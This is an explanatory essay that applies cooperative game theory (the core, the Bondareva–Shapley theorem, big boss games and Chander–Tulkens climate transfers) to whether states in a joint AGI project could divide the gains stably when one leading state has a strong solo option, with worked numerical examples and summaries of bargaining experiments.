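# Whether any division of the gains from a joint AGI project can satisfy every group of states when one of them could do nearly as well alone

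## What does it mean for the core of an AGI-sharing game to be empty?

In cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they can achieve together, the core of a joint venture is the set of divisions of the gains that give no party, and no group of parties, a reason to leave. Some ventures have many such divisions, some have exactly one, and some have none, in which case the core is empty.

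Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. Several writers have proposed that states build AGI through a joint project, a single programme that they own and run together, and share the proceeds. The states would not be equal partners. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier AI on their own. The state that is furthest ahead (the leader) can therefore compare any share the others offer it with its solo option, which is what it could secure without them.

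The other states (the followers) may also have an alternative. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, lists reasons for the US to join such a project instead of going alone, including shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. It also lists threats the other countries could make, including starting their own AGI programme. The followers' joint fall-back is what they can secure together without the leader. A division of the gains has to beat both the leader's alternative and the followers' joint fall-back, and it isn't obvious that such a division always exists.

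### One leader and one follower

Take two states, a leader L and a follower A. Suppose the joint project would yield 100 in total, L could get 90 alone, and A could get nothing alone. (These numbers are made up for illustration, as are those in the three-state example further down.)

In game theory, a coalition can be a single player, several players acting together, or all the players. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff it can secure for its members. Here, v(L) = 90, v(A) = 0 and v(LA) = 100.

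If the agreement gives L only 85, L leaves. If it gives L 90 or more, L has no reason to leave. Neither does A, which gets the rest and would have nothing on its own. The core is the set of these stable divisions, which runs from 90 for L and 10 for A to 100 for L and nothing for A. Cooperation creates a surplus of 10 over what the two states could get separately, but the core doesn't determine how they should divide it.

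*Cooperative Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Manea 2017), gives the general version, in which two players split one unit and can get p and q on their own. The core contains every split that gives the first player at least p and the second at least q, and such a split exists as long as p + q is no more than 1. So with two states, the core is empty only when the joint project is worth less than the two solo efforts combined, and in that case nobody should want the project.

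The example rests on two assumptions. The first is that states can make transfers, which are payments that move payoff between them one for one. If L gives up 5, A gains exactly 5. Serrano's encyclopedia article *Cooperative Games* (2007) describes this as having an underlying money that carries payoff between players at a one-to-one rate.

The other assumption is that there are no externalities, meaning that one coalition's actions or membership don't affect the payoffs of states outside it. Serrano's basic model leaves such effects out, so v(S) is a fixed number whatever the outsiders do. This looks doubtful for AGI, since what a follower can get alone presumably depends a good deal on what the leader is building. With externalities, v(S) has no definite value until someone specifies how the outsiders respond to a departure. One option is the gamma assumption, under which the remaining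 states split up and each acts for itself. The definitions below take the values of v(S) as given.

### The formal definition

Let N be the set of all the states in the game, and let x(S) be the total that a proposed division pays to the members of coalition S. The division is in the core if it meets two requirements:

- x(N) = v(N), so the shares add up to exactly what the whole set can produce;
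- x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, so no coalition gets less than it could secure by itself.

Game theorists say that a coalition "blocks" a division if it could do better alone. Serrano traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 described the coalition-proof allocations of an economy as "final settlements", and credits Donald Gillies with rediscovering it and bringing it into game theory in 1959.

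Most of the difficulty comes from having to satisfy every group of states. With only L and A, the groups to satisfy are the two single states. With a second follower, B, there are three single states and three pairs, and a division that satisfies each state on its own can still fail because some pair would do better by leaving together.

### What emptiness does and doesn't imply

The core is empty when, under every possible division of the gains, some group could do better by leaving. Serrano and Manea both use the three-player majority game to show how this can happen. In an AGI version of the game, three states, A, B and C, are equally advanced. Any two of them, or all three together, could build a project worth 100, but a single state could build nothing.

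Suppose A, B and C split the 100 equally. A and B then have about 67 between them, so they could leave and take 50 each. C would then have nothing, so it could offer A 60 to switch partners and keep 40 for itself. That would leave B with nothing, and B could offer C more than 40. Every division is open to this kind of defection. Each state belongs to two pairs, so the three pair totals always add up to 200, and at least one pair must be getting 67 or less when it could have 100.

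There is no leader in this game and no solo option worth anything. The instability comes entirely from the pairs.

Serrano describes an empty core as a situation of "strong instability". A result by Perry and Reny, included in Manea's notes, makes this more concrete. In their bargaining procedure, any player may at any moment propose a coalition and a division of its worth. The proposal binds once all its members accept, and they can then leave with their shares or wait for something better. Perry and Reny showed that every stationary equilibrium, in which each player's behaviour depends only on who is still present and which proposals are on the table, ends in a core division. So if the core is empty, the procedure has no stationary equilibrium, meaning no steady pattern of offers and acceptances that all the players would want to keep to.

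This doesn't make cooperation worthless. In the majority game it is worth 100, against zero for states that stay apart. It doesn't make cooperation impossible either. Two of the states could go ahead and leave the third out. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) works with a weaker kind of stability that fits this case, in which the players may form several separate groups and each group only has to be safe from break-aways within itself. A and B sharing 100 pass that test however they split it, since neither would get anything alone. (The test ignores the possibility that C tempts one of them away.)

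All three could also sign a treaty whose division is outside the core and stick to it, because leaving is slow or expensive, or because nobody trusts the new partner. The core is a prediction for what Serrano calls "unfettered coalitional interaction", where any group can form and act on its own agreement, and states rarely have that much freedom.

Even when the core is empty, someone can still propose a fair division. The Shapley value, another standard concept, assigns each player the average of what it adds to the coalitions it might join, which in the majority game is a third for each state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats all such concepts, including the core, as accounts of how a surplus ought to be divided. Serrano instead treats the core as predictive and uses the Shapley value as his example of a norm. His reading is more useful here because the question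 is whether states would stay in a project, not whether they should be content with their shares.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Nobody can show that a core is empty by trying every way to divide 100, because there are infinitely many. In 1963 Olga Bondareva found a test that uses only the worth of each coalition, and Shapley (1967) found it independently in *On balanced sets and cores*.

Each state can be thought of as having one unit of time to divide among coalitions. If a coalition S operates for a fraction λ(S) of the time, every member contributes that fraction of its time, and the coalition produces λ(S) times v(S). The fractions are called balancing weights if, for each state, the weights of all the coalitions containing it add up to 1, so that its time is exactly used up. For example, L could spend half its time with A and half with B, while A and B spend their other halves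 with each other. Each of the three pairs then has weight ½.

The theorem is that the core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable produces more than the whole set working together full time. In symbols, for every set of balancing weights,

Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N), where the sum runs over all coalitions S.

The timetable is a way of adding up the demands of overlapping coalitions without counting any state more than once, not a proposal that states run AGI projects part-time.

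One direction of the proof assumes that a core division exists. Such a division gives each coalition S at least v(S). If we multiply each of these inequalities by λ(S) and add them up, each state's share appears with a total weight of 1. The shares sum to v(N), so v(N) must be at least Σ λ(S) · v(S).

Manea uses linear programming to prove the other direction. Finding the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition is a minimisation problem. Its dual is to find the output of the most productive timetable, and the two problems always have the same answer. So if no timetable produces more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition.

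There are also infinitely many timetables, but only a few of them matter. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, count six that need checking for three players. One of these is the whole set working full time, which gives only v(N) ≤ v(N). The remaining five are the conditions for a leader L and two followers A and B:

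| Condition | Timetable behind it |
|---|---|
| v(L) + v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(N) | each state alone |
| v(L) + v(AB) ≤ v(N) | leader alone, followers together |
| v(A) + v(LB) ≤ v(N) | A alone, leader with B |
| v(B) + v(LA) ≤ v(N) | B alone, leader with A |
| v(LA) + v(LB) + v(AB) ≤ 2v(N) | all three pairs, half the time each |

Some division satisfies every coalition if and only if all five conditions hold. The majority game fails the condition on pairs, since 100 + 100 + 100 is more than 200, but meets the other four. The condition v(L) + v(AB) ≤ v(N) means that what the leader could get alone plus what the followers could get together can't exceed the total. For a given total, the larger one of these is, the lower the limit on the other.

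The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of players. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues count six timetables for three players, 42 for four and over 132 million for seven. With many states, it is easier to write down the core inequalities and use a computer to look for a solution.

A game is superadditive if merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total worth. In a superadditive game, only the condition on the pairs can fail, because the other four require only that splitting the whole set into separate groups doesn't raise the total. Superadditivity is usually assumed because a merged coalition could always keep operating as two separate groups, but the assumption is less certain for AGI. Forethought lists extra bureaucracy and harder information security among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a US-only one, and if those drawbacks were large enough,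 admitting another member would shrink the total.

*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* covers games where each group's worth is found by solving a planning problem with some all-or-nothing choices. A model of what one player does alone doesn't determine what a group would do together, and the modeller's assumptions about groups can determine whether the game is superadditive and whether its core is empty.

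### Existing work on AGI

No published work appears to have computed the core of a game about an AGI project, though the search could easily have missed a paper. AI researchers do use the idea for other purposes. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) applies a closely related concept, the least core, which makes the largest incentive any group has to leave as small as possible. The paper uses it to decide how to pay the players, who are people whose work feeds into AI-generated content.

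Game-theoretic models of the AGI race itself mostly have two players and no coalitions. Each player chooses an action, and the analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Pausing becomes each state's best choice once the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the gains from winning. In part of the model, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard keeps racing. The frontrunner cannot pay the laggard to stop, because the model has no transfers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, likewise models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United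 States and China.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to an argument about the core, in a short passage on whether a state that is far ahead would join an AI treaty at all. Such a state would stay out if it were confident enough of winning, valued winning enough and thought catastrophe unlikely enough. But under plausible assumptions, even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might do better inside the treaty, and the laggard could offer concessions to win over a leader that was still reluctant.

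Those concessions are effectively transfers, and the reasoning is the same as in the example with 100 and 90, where the leader joins if its share is at least as large as what it could get alone. But that model also has only two players. With two players, the only condition for a non-empty core is v(L) + v(A) ≤ v(LA), which holds for any project worth doing. The pairs condition, which can fail even when merging groups never reduces their total value, applies only with three or more players.

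## Does a strong solo option empty the core by itself?

With three states, a strong solo option can't empty the core as long as merging two coalitions never lowers their total worth. With four states it can, but only if the followers could also build something of value without the leader. Both claims assume games without externalities, where each coalition's worth is a fixed number. The AGI examples again use made-up numbers.

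### An indispensable leader

Suppose the followers can make nothing of value without the leader, however many of them join forces, and adding a member to a coalition never lowers its worth (monotonicity). Then the core is never empty, because giving all of v(N) to the leader is always stable.

Any coalition that includes the leader receives v(N) in total. It could make at most v(N) on its own, because adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. A coalition without the leader receives nothing, which is also all it could make on its own. So no state or group of states can do better by leaving.

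This proof does not use the solo option v(L), so the core is non-empty whether the leader could make nothing alone or 99 out of 100. Solymosi (2022), in *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes*, credits Yves Sprumont with a slightly stronger version from 1990. In that version, if the indispensable player takes the whole worth of every coalition it belongs to, no member's payoff falls when the coalition admits someone new.

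Being indispensable is different from having a strong solo option. The lecture slides *Cooperative Game Theory* (2026) include a game in which Charlie has $4, Marcie and Pattie have $3 each, and the cheapest tub of ice cream costs $7. Charlie can buy nothing alone, so his solo option is worth zero. But Marcie and Pattie can't buy anything without him either, so he is indispensable. Conversely, an AGI leader could have a solo option of 90 out of 100 while the followers had a modest programme of their own, and then it wouldn't be indispensable in this sense. (A valuable solo option does mean that no *other* state is indispensable.)

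Giving everything to the leader is the easiest stable division to find, but there may be others that give the followers much more. Solymosi has an example with one indispensable player and three others. With the players renamed L, A, B and C, the worths are v(LA) = 2, v(LB) = v(LAB) = 3, v(LC) = v(LAC) = 4, v(LBC) = 5 and v(N) = 8, and every other coalition is worth zero. The core includes a division that gives L only 1, with 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. L can't do better by leaving with C, for example, because the two could make only 4 and C already gets 3, which would leave L with 1 again.

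That division would be awkward for a project that grows by admitting members. If L and B started alone, they would have 3 to share. Neither could start above its final payoff without losing later, so they would have to split it 1 and 2. Likewise, L and C would have to split their 4 as 1 and 3. Keeping all three at those payoffs would take 6, but L, B and C together have only 5, so someone has to lose when the third member joins, even though the final division is stable.

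The proof also needs monotonicity. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) studies households and firms that can share electricity only through an aggregator, a company that manages the exchange. The aggregator is therefore indispensable, but each household or firm may have to pay a fixed fee to join, and with such fees the core can be empty.

One of their examples has three producers, who can share 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, and one consumer, who can take 5.5. Each unit shared is worth 1. The two larger producers already supply 5 units, so the smallest one adds only half a unit. If the fee is above 0.5, the community is worth more without that producer. The producer gets zero by staying out, so it won't accept less than that for joining. The others must then get less in total than they could make without it, so they would rather leave, and the core is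 empty. An AGI project would have something like this fee if each new member brought extra bureaucracy or made secrets harder to keep.

### Projects that either succeed or fail

In an all-or-nothing project, each coalition can build either the whole project, which is worth 100, or nothing. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) states as a folklore theorem that the core of such a game is empty if and only if no player is indispensable.

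If the other states can make 100 without A, then A can't receive anything in a stable division. When the same is true of every state, no state can receive anything, but the shares have to add up to 100. This is why the majority game between three equally advanced states has no stable division. But if several states are indispensable, any division of the 100 among them is stable.

The theorem no longer holds if players might fail to deliver. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* shows that a core can then exist even if no player is indispensable. In the majority game, suppose each state has an independent 70% chance of delivering its part. A pair succeeds 49% of the time, so it is worth 49. All three together succeed if at least two deliver, which happens about 78% of the time. An equal split gives each pair about 52, more than it could expect alone, so no state has a reason to leave. The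 third state now earns a share because it serves as a backup. If all three states are equally reliable, the core exists up to a 75% chance of delivery and is empty above that.

### Big boss games

In 1988, Muto, Nakayama, Potters and Tijs worked out how much each player can get in what they called big boss games, where one player is indispensable and one further condition holds. Their result uses a player's marginal contribution, the amount the full set of players would lose without that player. For follower A, this is M(A) = v(N) − v(N without A).

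Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players in Big Boss games*, give three conditions:

- the game is monotonic;
- any coalition without the boss is worth zero;
- any group of followers adds at least as much to the whole set as the sum of its members' marginal contributions.

In such a game, the core consists of the divisions in which each follower gets between zero and its marginal contribution, and the boss gets the rest.

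A follower A can't get more than M(A), because the remaining states would then be sharing less than they could make without A, and they would drop it. The third condition makes this cap sufficient. If the boss leaves with some of the followers, the departing group saves the shares of those who stay behind, which are at most the sum of their marginal contributions. But it also loses what those followers add together, which is at least that sum, so it loses at least as much as it saves.

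The ice-cream game meets all three conditions. Charlie and either of the others can buy 500 grams, and all three can buy 750. Marcie and Pattie each have a marginal contribution of 250 grams, so each gets between 0 and 250. Charlie gets at least 250, even though he could buy nothing alone.

The solo option doesn't appear in this description of the core. Zinchenko's *On Polytope of (0-1)-normal Big Boss Games* notes that games with the same total and the same marginal contributions have the same core. Suppose the leader L and followers A and B can make 100 together, L can make 98 with either follower, and the followers can make nothing without L. Each follower adds 2 to the full group, so L gets between 96 and 100 in the core, whether L could make 0, 50 or 96 alone. L's power here comes entirely from being able to drop either follower and lose only 2.

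If L could make 97 alone, the third condition would fail, because the two followers together would add only 3, less than the sum of what each adds. L's minimum would then rise to 97. The proof for an indispensable leader shows that the core would still not be empty.

The core can leave followers with nothing. Zinchenko considers six-player games in which a boss needs a certain number of the five followers to produce anything, and any of them will do. If the boss needs one partner, each follower is replaceable and has a marginal contribution of zero, so the boss gets everything. The same is true if the boss needs four, since the fifth follower can replace any of them. The Shapley value, which averages what a player adds to the coalitions it might join, gives the boss five sixths of the total when it needs one partner and one third when it needs four.

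Guardiola and Meca prefer a compromise to either extreme. They start from the τ-value, which in a big boss game gives each follower half its marginal contribution and lies at the centre of the core. In the example with 98, A and B would get 1 each and L would get 98. They then consider the line of divisions through the core that give every follower the same percentage of its marginal contribution, and choose the one closest to the Shapley value.

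They mention markets for information as one application, where the boss is the trader who starts with the information and the others want access to it. An AGI leader that already had the key methods would be in a similar position, provided the others could make no progress without it.

### Three states, when the followers can build something

Without that proviso, A and B can make something together. Let v(N) = 100 and v(L) = 90. Neither A nor B can make anything alone, and L can make 92 with either of them.

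Suppose first that v(AB) = 5. L needs at least 90, and A and B need at least 5 between them, which leaves 5 to bargain over. L therefore gets between 90 and 95 in any stable division. Neither follower can get more than 8, because L and the other follower could make 92 without it. Shares of 92, 4 and 4 are stable, for instance. L's solo option limits the followers to 10 between them, but it doesn't empty the core.

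Suppose instead that v(AB) = 15. L still needs 90 and the followers together now need 15, which adds up to more than the 100 the joint project is worth, so the core is empty. But this is a strange case to worry about, because the joint project is worth less than two separate projects, one run by L and the other by A and B. A looser treaty that let the two programmes run side by side would be worth 105, and it would have a stable division, with 90 for L and 7.5 for each follower.

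*Cooperative Game Theory* gives another example. One player can make 12 alone, any pair can make 18, and all three can make 24. The game is monotonic, since adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. But the core is empty, because the strong player alone and the other two as a pair would make 30 in total, more than the 24 that all three make together. Monotonicity no longer guarantees a nonempty core once the weaker players can produce something without the strong one.

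In the third, more troubling case, v(AB) is 5 again, but L can make 98 with either follower. Each follower now adds only 2 to the whole set, so the two of them can get at most 4 in a stable division. They could make 5 by leaving together, so the core is empty. This time splitting up doesn't raise the total, since L alone and the pair AB would make 95 between them.

The core is empty whether or not L has a strong solo option. If v(L) fell from 90 to 0, the core would still be empty, because each follower would still add only 2 to the full project, and A and B could still make 5 without L. The core is empty because A and B are substitutes inside the joint project, where L gains a lot from one follower and very little from a second, but complements outside it, where neither can build anything without the other.

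This generalises to every superadditive game with three states. In such a game, the only balancing condition for a non-empty core that can fail is v(LA) + v(LB) + v(AB) ≤ 2v(N), which doesn't include v(L). A better solo option can still affect this condition indirectly, because L with a follower can make at least as much as L alone, so v(LA) and v(LB) may have to rise with v(L). But if they stay the same, raising v(L) only narrows the range of stable divisions and can't empty the core until the states would gain more in total without a joint project.

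### Four states, when the solo option is decisive

With a third follower, C, this is no longer true. Consider the following game:

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| all four states | 100 |
| L, A and B | 99 |
| L, C and one of A or B | v(L) + 15 |
| C with A, with B, or with both | 15 |
| L alone, or L with one follower | v(L) |
| any other coalition | 0 |

C has something that a follower programme needs, perhaps a chip industry or a large supply of power. The leader, L, already has its own, so C adds only 1 to the joint project. Outside the project, A and B are each useless without C, but L benefits a good deal from having both of them.

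L, A and B could make 99 without C, so C can't get more than 1. A and C could make 15 together, so A needs at least 14, and B needs at least 14 for the same reason. The followers therefore need at least 29 in total, which leaves at most 71 for L. If v(L) is exactly 71, the only stable division is 71 for L, 14 each for A and B, and 1 for C. If v(L) is 80, the four need at least 109 in total, but only 100 is available, so the core is empty.

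The project could give the followers less in total and still keep A and B from leaving with C, by giving 15 to C and nothing to A or B. L would then keep 85. But L, A and B would have only that 85 between them, and they could make 99 by excluding C. The leader's claim therefore conflicts with both A and B's threats to leave with C, which raise the total the followers must receive, and the threat by L, A and B to exclude C, which prevents the project from keeping that total down by giving 15 to C alone.

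When v(L) is 80, the game is still superadditive. If L worked alone and the three followers worked together, they would make 95 in total, less than the 100 from the joint project, and no other split would make more than 99. Cooperation by all four therefore produces the most, unlike in cases where the states would do better apart, but no division of the proceeds satisfies every group.

In one Bondareva–Shapley timetable, L spends half its time alone and half with A and B, while C spends half its time with A and half with B, so every state's time is fully used. With v(L) = 80, this timetable produces half of 80 + 99 + 15 + 15, or 104.5, which is more than 100. With three states, L works alone only in timetables where the states have split into separate groups full-time. The solo option can enter other kinds of conditions only when there are at least four states.

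Checking only the most symmetrical timetables can miss a problem. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues list one such timetable for four players, in which one player spends a third of its time with each of the others, and those three spend their remaining time as a trio. If L is the player who rotates and v(L) is 80, that timetable produces only 90, which doesn't reveal the problem.

The result depends heavily on w, the amount A or B could make with C, which was 15 above. If the other entries of 15 in the table also change to w, the followers need 2w − 1 in total, and the core is non-empty only if v(L) + 2w is at most 101. Splitting up beats the joint project only when v(L) + w is more than 100.

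| What A or B can make with C (w) | Highest v(L) with a non-empty core | v(L) above which splitting up is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 95 |
| 10 | 81 | 90 |
| 15 | 71 | 85 |
| 20 | 61 | 80 |

The followers' fall-back in effect counts twice. A and B must each receive a share that reflects a threat only one of them could carry out, since C can't give its full effort to two rival projects. A leader that could make 90 alone is compatible with a stable agreement if w is 5 but not if it is 10. This double counting also depends on C being nearly worthless to the leader. If L, A and B could make only 85 without C, then C could receive up to 15, and with w = 15 the core would be non-empty for any v(L) up to 85.

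So far, v(N) has stayed fixed at 100 while the solo option rose. Suppose instead that a technical advance adds 10 to the leader's solo worth and to the worth of every coalition that includes the leader, including the whole set. Any division that was stable before is still stable once the leader's share rises by 10. A large v(L) alone is therefore little evidence that the core is empty, because the solo option threatens the core only when it rises faster than the worth of the joint project and leaves less for everyone else.

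### Laboratory bargaining with one strong player

Experimenters have tested whether people in a strong position get the share they would have in the core. In *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, Murnighan and Roth (1977) had groups of three bargain, with one monopolist and two weaker players in each group. In the standard version of this game, the monopolist can share a prize with either weaker player, but no player can earn anything alone, and the two weaker players can't earn anything together. Because the monopolist can replace either weaker player with the other, the only division in the core gives the monopolist the whole prize.

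Murnighan and Roth ran six conditions, which differed in how much the players knew and whether they could communicate. The monopolist's payoff depended heavily on the condition. The core depends only on what each coalition can earn, so it can't explain that variation.

*Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game* (1978) followed this up with seven rounds of play in groups of seven to twelve, again with one monopolist. It reports that the monopolist had a great deal of power, especially when the players couldn't communicate. The monopolist's payoff rose over the rounds and approached the core in most conditions. This payoff was considerably higher than in the three-person game, but the difference between groups of seven and twelve was negligible.

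The comparison across group sizes isn't strong evidence for the core, which gives the monopolist everything at every size. If the monopolist needs only one partner, Zinchenko's formula gives it a Shapley value of two thirds of the prize with three players, six sevenths with seven and eleven twelfths with twelve. The Shapley value would therefore also rise a lot between three and seven players and only slightly between seven and twelve. The rise over successive rounds is better evidence, because it suggests players moved towards the core as they gained experience.

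Communication plausibly helps the weaker players by making it easier for them to agree to hold out for more and to keep that agreement. Such an agreement has no effect on the core, because the monopolist can always offer one of them slightly more to abandon it. Who can talk to whom also seems to matter. *How communication links influence coalition bargaining* (2003) describes a three-person experiment in which restricting these links strongly affected the outcome, and not always in the way that theory predicted.

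More recent work covers related situations without testing the core directly. Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016) studied a monopolist that supplies several competing firms. Without communication, total output was at the competitive level. When the monopolist could chat privately with each firm, output fell about halfway to the monopoly level. When all three firms could chat openly, they reached the full monopoly outcome, but the buyers gained a large bargaining advantage over the monopolist, the strong player in this setting.

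Committee experiments give the strong player a formal veto instead of a monopoly. According to *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games* (2007), players with a veto held out for larger shares than members of committees without a veto player, and players without a veto accepted smaller shares. Coalition partners generally demanded more than the equilibrium prediction, except for veto players in committees with no urgency.

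In *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, Sethi and Verriest model negotiations in which today's agreement becomes the starting point for later bargaining. In their model, a player with a veto can sometimes gain by giving the others more influence over proposals, because this breaks up cooperation between them. They say their theory fits the existing experiments better than earlier models.

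States would negotiate an AGI project openly and at length, so these results suggest that a leader would often get less than the most it could get in the core. The agreement could still be stable. In the three-state game where the leader gets between 90 and 95, followers could bargain it down from 95 to 91 and the division would still be in the core. The monopolist in the Murnighan and Roth experiments had much more to lose, because it earned nothing without a partner and had to bargain over the whole prize, while a leader that can make 90 alone bargains only over the remaining 10.

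## How do the Chander–Tulkens transfers guarantee a core in climate economics?

The games so far gave every coalition a fixed worth, but in a race to build AGI, what the leader can get alone depends on what the followers do after it leaves. Climate economists face the same difficulty. A country that leaves a climate treaty is still affected by everyone else's emissions, so calculating what it gains by leaving requires an assumption about how much the others would emit.

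In the 1990s, the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens proposed a rule for payments between countries. They proved that, under certain conditions, these payments give no country or group of countries a reason to leave the agreement. In the simplest case, the proof holds however much stronger one country is than the others.

### The model

Each country i chooses its emissions, p_i. Emissions come from production, so emitting more brings the country a gain, g_i(p_i), although each extra unit adds less than the one before. Total emissions, P, harm every country. In the simplest version the harm is proportional to the total, and π_i is country i's marginal harm, meaning the harm it suffers from each extra unit emitted anywhere. Its payoff is

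g_i(p_i) − π_i · P.

Research on climate agreements typically assumes that each country gains from its own emissions and is harmed by total emissions, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). In those models, each additional unit of emissions usually does more harm than the last, which we can ignore for now.

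The same model can describe a race to AGI if p_i stands for how hard state i races. Suppose the gain from racing is a_i·p_i − p_i²/2, where a_i is the state's productive strength. The leader L has a strength of 20, and the followers A and B have 6 each. Racing also makes an accident or a conflict more likely. L fears this less than the followers do, so each unit of racing by any state lowers L's payoff by 1 and each follower's by 2. These numbers are made up, and whether racing works like pollution is a separate question. A payoff of zero means that a state is as well off as if nobody raced.

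### Racing with and without an agreement

Without an agreement, each state races harder until another unit of racing would harm it more than it benefits it. The next unit is worth a_i − p_i to state i, so L stops at p_L = 19, where that benefit, 20 − p_L, equals the harm of 1. Each follower stops at 4. These choices are the Nash equilibrium.

Total racing is 27. L gains 199.5 from its own racing and suffers 27 in harm, which leaves it with 172.5. Each follower gains 16 and suffers 54, so it ends up at −38.

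Each state ignores the harm it does to the others. The total payoff is highest when every state counts the harm to all three, which is π_N = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 per unit of racing. L then slows to 15 and each follower to 1, which cuts total racing from 27 to 17.

| | L | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing without an agreement | 19 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| Payoff without an agreement | 172.5 | −38 | −38 | 96.5 |
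| Efficient racing | 15 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Payoff from efficient racing, before payments | 170.5 | −28.5 | −28.5 | 113.5 |

The agreement raises the total payoff by 17, but L loses 2 because it gives up 12 in gains from racing and gets only 10 from the 10-unit drop in racing worldwide. So L wouldn't sign unless someone paid it.

Some of the states can also cooperate while the rest don't. Suppose L and A act together while B acts alone. L and A then count the harm to each other, 3 per unit, but not the harm to B. L races at 17 and A at 3, while B stays at 4. Together L and A get 137, slightly more than the 134.5 they would get without any agreement.

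Climate economists call this a partial agreement Nash equilibrium. The coalition acts as a single player to maximize its members' total payoff, and each outsider does what is best for itself. B's choice doesn't change here, because each unit of racing lowers B's payoff by 2, however much racing there already is.

### What would the outsiders do?

Chander and Tulkens rejected two common ways of predicting how the remaining states would respond to a departure.

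Under one of them, a departing coalition expects the outsiders to do whatever hurts it most. If L left, A and B might each race at 12, the point where they no longer gain anything from racing. L's payoff would then fall to 156.5, but A and B would each get −86, when they could have had −38 by doing what was best for themselves. They could reduce L's payoff further by racing even harder, but their own payoffs would also fall further.

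L would have little reason to believe such a threat. An analyst who assumed that L believed it would conclude that L would stay in an agreement that gave it only 160, even though L could expect 172.5 by leaving. If countries were willing to pollute without limit out of spite, no country would ever gain by leaving a treaty, and almost any division of the gains would look stable.

The opposite approach assumes that outsiders don't react at all. If L left and A and B kept racing at only 1 each, L could go back to 19 and get 178.5. If A or B left while the others continued to restrain themselves, the one that left would get −24. To keep all three states in, the agreement would have to give them a total of 178.5 − 24 − 24 = 130.5, but it has only 113.5, so the core would be empty.

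But A and B restrained themselves as part of a deal with L. Once L has gone back to racing at 19, each of them would do better by racing harder too. This approach therefore overstates the gain from leaving, because it assumes the remaining states keep making sacrifices for a state that has stopped making any. The first approach understates that gain because it assumes they would hurt themselves to punish the leaver.

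Chander and Tulkens therefore used the gamma assumption, in which the states outside a coalition split up and each does what is best for itself. Under the rival delta assumption, they stay together. With the gamma assumption, a coalition's worth is what its members get in the partial agreement Nash equilibrium, and the gamma-core is the core calculated from these worths. Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, traces the assumption to work published by Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz in 1983.

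Under the gamma assumption, if one state leaves, the others stop cooperating too, which produces the no-agreement outcome. So v(L) is 172.5, and v(A) and v(B) are −38 each. If A and B leave together, they count the 4 units of harm that each unit of racing does to the two of them, so each races at 2 while L races at 19. Their combined worth is −72, compared with −76 without cooperation.

A country is deterred from leaving the agreement because the others would then stop cooperating, and it would lose its share of the gains. As Grabisch and colleagues explain, Chander and Tulkens didn't need countries to threaten further punishment, which many models of repeated games require.

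Other climate economists dispute that they would all stop. According to Stamatopoulos, Chander offered a further defence in 2017 by showing that every division in the gamma-core corresponds to an equilibrium of a game in which countries can keep forming coalitions indefinitely.

### The transfer rule

The payments work in two steps. First, the agreement refunds each country's cost of restraint, which is the gain it gives up by cutting its emissions from the no-agreement level to the efficient one. Then it charges the total cost of restraint to the countries in proportion to their marginal harm. Writing c_i for country i's own cost and C for the total, its net payment is

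T_i = c_i − (π_i / π_N) · C,

where a positive number means that the country receives money. The charges add up to C and so do the refunds, so the scheme needs no money from outside.

In the example, restraint costs L 12 and each follower 10.5, for a total of 33. L suffers one fifth of the harm from each unit of racing, so it pays one fifth of the total, or 6.6. It gets 12 back, so it receives 5.4 net. Each follower pays two fifths of the total, or 13.2, and gets 10.5 back, so it pays 2.7 net. The final payoffs are 175.9 for L and −31.2 for each follower.

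Under this rule, no state loses money by making the biggest cuts. Each state's payment depends on how much it would benefit from less racing anywhere. The followers pay L here because the race harms them more. Their weaker production does not enter the formula.

The table compares these payoffs with what each coalition could get by leaving:

| Coalition | Payoff if it leaves | Payoff with the transfers |
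|---|---|---|
| L | 172.5 | 175.9 |
| A or B alone | −38 | −31.2 |
| L and one follower | 137 | 144.7 |
| A and B | −72 | −62.4 |

No coalition does better by leaving. Without the transfers, L would leave to get 172.5 instead of 170.5, though none of the pairs would.

### Why the rule works when harm is proportional

Chander and Tulkens proved that the transfers produce a division in the gamma-core whenever harm is proportional to total emissions.

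Let R be the total cut in emissions. Country i avoids π_i · R of harm. It also loses c_i by restraining itself, but the refund cancels that loss and leaves only its charge. So its gain from the agreement is

π_i · R − (π_i / π_N) · C = (π_i / π_N) · (π_N · R − C).

The last bracket is the total gain from the agreement, which is the harm that everyone avoids minus the total cost of restraint. Each country's share of this gain therefore equals its share of the harm. In the example, racing falls by 10 units, which avoids 50 in harm at a cost of 33, so the gain is 17. L gets a fifth of this, or 3.4, and each follower gets two fifths, or 6.8.

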